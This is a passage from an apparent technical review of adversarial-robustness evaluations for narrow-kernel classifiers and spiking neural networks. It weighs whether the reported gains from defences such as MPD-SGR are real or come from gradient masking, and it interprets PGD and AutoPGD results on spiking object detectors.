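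But narrow kernels also fall off faster with distance, which makes gradient attacks more likely to stall. Robustness and a stalled attack would both raise accuracy under PGD. A BPDA-style attack could help tell them apart by computing the output with the narrow kernel and the gradient with a wider one. In the two-point example, following the gradient from σ = 2 leads straight to the boundary of the σ = 0.2 classifier. Yadav and colleagues do not report an attack of this kind.

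### Spiking networks

Spiking networks are even less suited to gradient attacks. A spiking neuron adds up its inputs over several time steps in its membrane potential, which gradually leaks away. When the potential passes a threshold, the neuron outputs 1 and resets. Otherwise it outputs 0. The output's slope with respect to the potential is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined, so both training and attacks use a surrogate gradient, such as a triangle that is non-zero only near the threshold.

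*MPD-SGR* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a defence that trains the network to keep membrane potentials out of the range where the surrogate gradient is non-zero. If potentials are normally distributed and the range extends one standard deviation on each side of the threshold, moving the mean from the threshold to two standard deviations below it reduces the share of neurons in the range from 68% to 16%. On CIFAR-10, the defence reached 20.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 8.6% for the best earlier method without adversarial training.

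Some of the gain is probably real, because an attacker has to push a potential farther to reach the threshold. But the defence also shrinks the gradient that the attack follows. Jiang and colleagues justify the defence with an inequality from Qin and colleagues, which bounds the change in loss by a gradient term plus the linearisation error. In a network of hard steps, the true gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the linearisation error accounts for the whole change. Reducing a surrogate gradient does not bound that error. Accuracy was lower under PGD than under FGSM (47.6%), as the first check requires, but an attack with a wider surrogate might still find more adversarial examples.

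*Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, 2026) reports one of the warning signs, a stronger attack doing less damage than a weaker one. Kang and Baek attacked four spiking networks that detect objects in photographs, and measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for finding the right objects in the right places. On one of the four, EMS-YOLO, ten steps of PGD at 8/255 reduced the score from 0.528 to 0.042. A stronger attack, 100 steps of AutoPGD, reduced it only to 0.056.

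The researchers argue that the gradients are nevertheless informative. Attacks transferred from other models had no effect, and more steps removed more of the detections. Ten steps of PGD removed 29% of them, and AutoPGD removed 89%. The AutoPGD result is good evidence that the attack was making progress, because its loss was the detector's total confidence, which falls as detections are removed. Average precision also depends on whether the remaining detections are correct, which the attack did not directly target.

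The first check assumes that the attack's loss and the reported score move together. This is nearly true for a classifier, where a high enough loss on the correct class means an error, but not for an object detector. The warning may also be due to noise, since Kang and Baek report that the score on clean images varied by up to 0.03 between runs, about twice the difference between the two attacks.
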